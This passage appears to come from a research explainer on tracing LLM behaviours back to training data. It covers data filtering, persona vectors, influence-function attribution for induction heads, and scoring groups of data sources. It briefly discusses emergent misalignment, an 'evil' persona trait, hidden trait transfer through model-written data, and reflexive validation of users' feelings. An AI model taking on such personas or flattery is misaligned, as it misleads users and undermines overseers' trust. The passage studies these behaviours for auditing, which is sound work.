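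For almost every behavior except refusal, removing documents chosen by these methods worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 50 of the 25,000 documents used "valid" together with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 2,500 documents chosen by any of the methods didn't make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid.

Training only on programming problems also brought out most of the behaviors, though some more weakly. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned an assistant persona with these habits, and that almost any assistant-style data would bring it out. However, programming data alone didn't increase refusal, while adding the documents that scored highest for refusal did. This may be why Reddy and colleagues could use filtering to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which depends heavily on refusal.

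The fine-tuned model gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, so the experiment may have missed moderate effects. When the researchers started from an earlier version of OLMo, trained on less assistant-style data, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the remark about feelings. This supports their explanation but limits how far the result applies.

### Tracing behavior back to pretraining

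If fine-tuning only brings out an existing persona, the fine-tuning examples trigger the persona but it originates in earlier data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form mostly early in pretraining. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but they already worked when the researchers applied them to later models. Vetter and colleagues, whose work Reddy and colleagues summarize, traced features linked to emergent misalignment back to pretraining documents. Artificial question-and-answer formats or phrasing written by other models seemed important.

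Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested a way of tracing parts of a model to pretraining data. They studied induction heads, the attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Their score is an influence function with two changes. It uses only the parameters θₕ of one head, and its target is f, a measure of how well that head does its job:

−∇L(zᵢ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇f, with all derivatives taken with respect to θₕ.

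Here L(zᵢ) is the loss on training example zᵢ, and H is the Hessian for those parameters. The target is already a direction in the head's parameter space, so there is no need to convert it from activations.

The researchers scored every training example from the period when the heads formed, in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They then repeated that part of training. Leaving out the gradients of the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. The highest-scoring examples were often repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and even meaningless repeated characters.

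In the 14-million-parameter model, the top 10% of examples with positive scores accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Yet the induction head still developed noticeably when the researchers left out a random 95% of the examples, and models trained with or without the top examples eventually reached similar scores. The top examples controlled how fast the heads formed, but ordinary text was enough to form them. Induction heads help predict almost any text, whereas a harmful persona that appears in fewer documents might depend more on particular sources.

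### Scoring groups instead of examples

Scoring whole groups is one way to deal with many weak examples. Contributions suit this well because they add up exactly, however small they are, when they follow the optimizer's actual steps. An auditor could total them by website, topic or the model that wrote the data, then divide by the number of examples to see which sources contributed most per example. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that group totals can be reliable even when individual scores are mostly noise.

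Kowal and colleagues tried something similar by grouping training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each active on only a few inputs. They scored the groups and removed the highest-scoring ones. Removing groups chosen with Concept Influence changed the "evil" trait more than removing groups chosen with ordinary influence functions.

The examples have to be grouped by whatever caused the behavior. Number lists written by a cat-loving teacher model and by a neutral one have the same topic and format, so grouping them by content would mix them together. Grouping them by the model that wrote them would separate them, but this requires records of where the data came from.

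Groups can also mask one another's effects, as near-copies do. If programming problems and reasoning problems can each bring out the assistant persona, deleting only one source may change nothing, even though deleting both would. An auditor should therefore train on each source alone as well as on everything except that source. With ten sources, this takes 21 runs per seed, including one on the full data. If every source produces the behavior by itself, as most did in Rosser and Lee's tests, removing one won't help, and the developer would have to change the starting model or add training that discourages the behavior.
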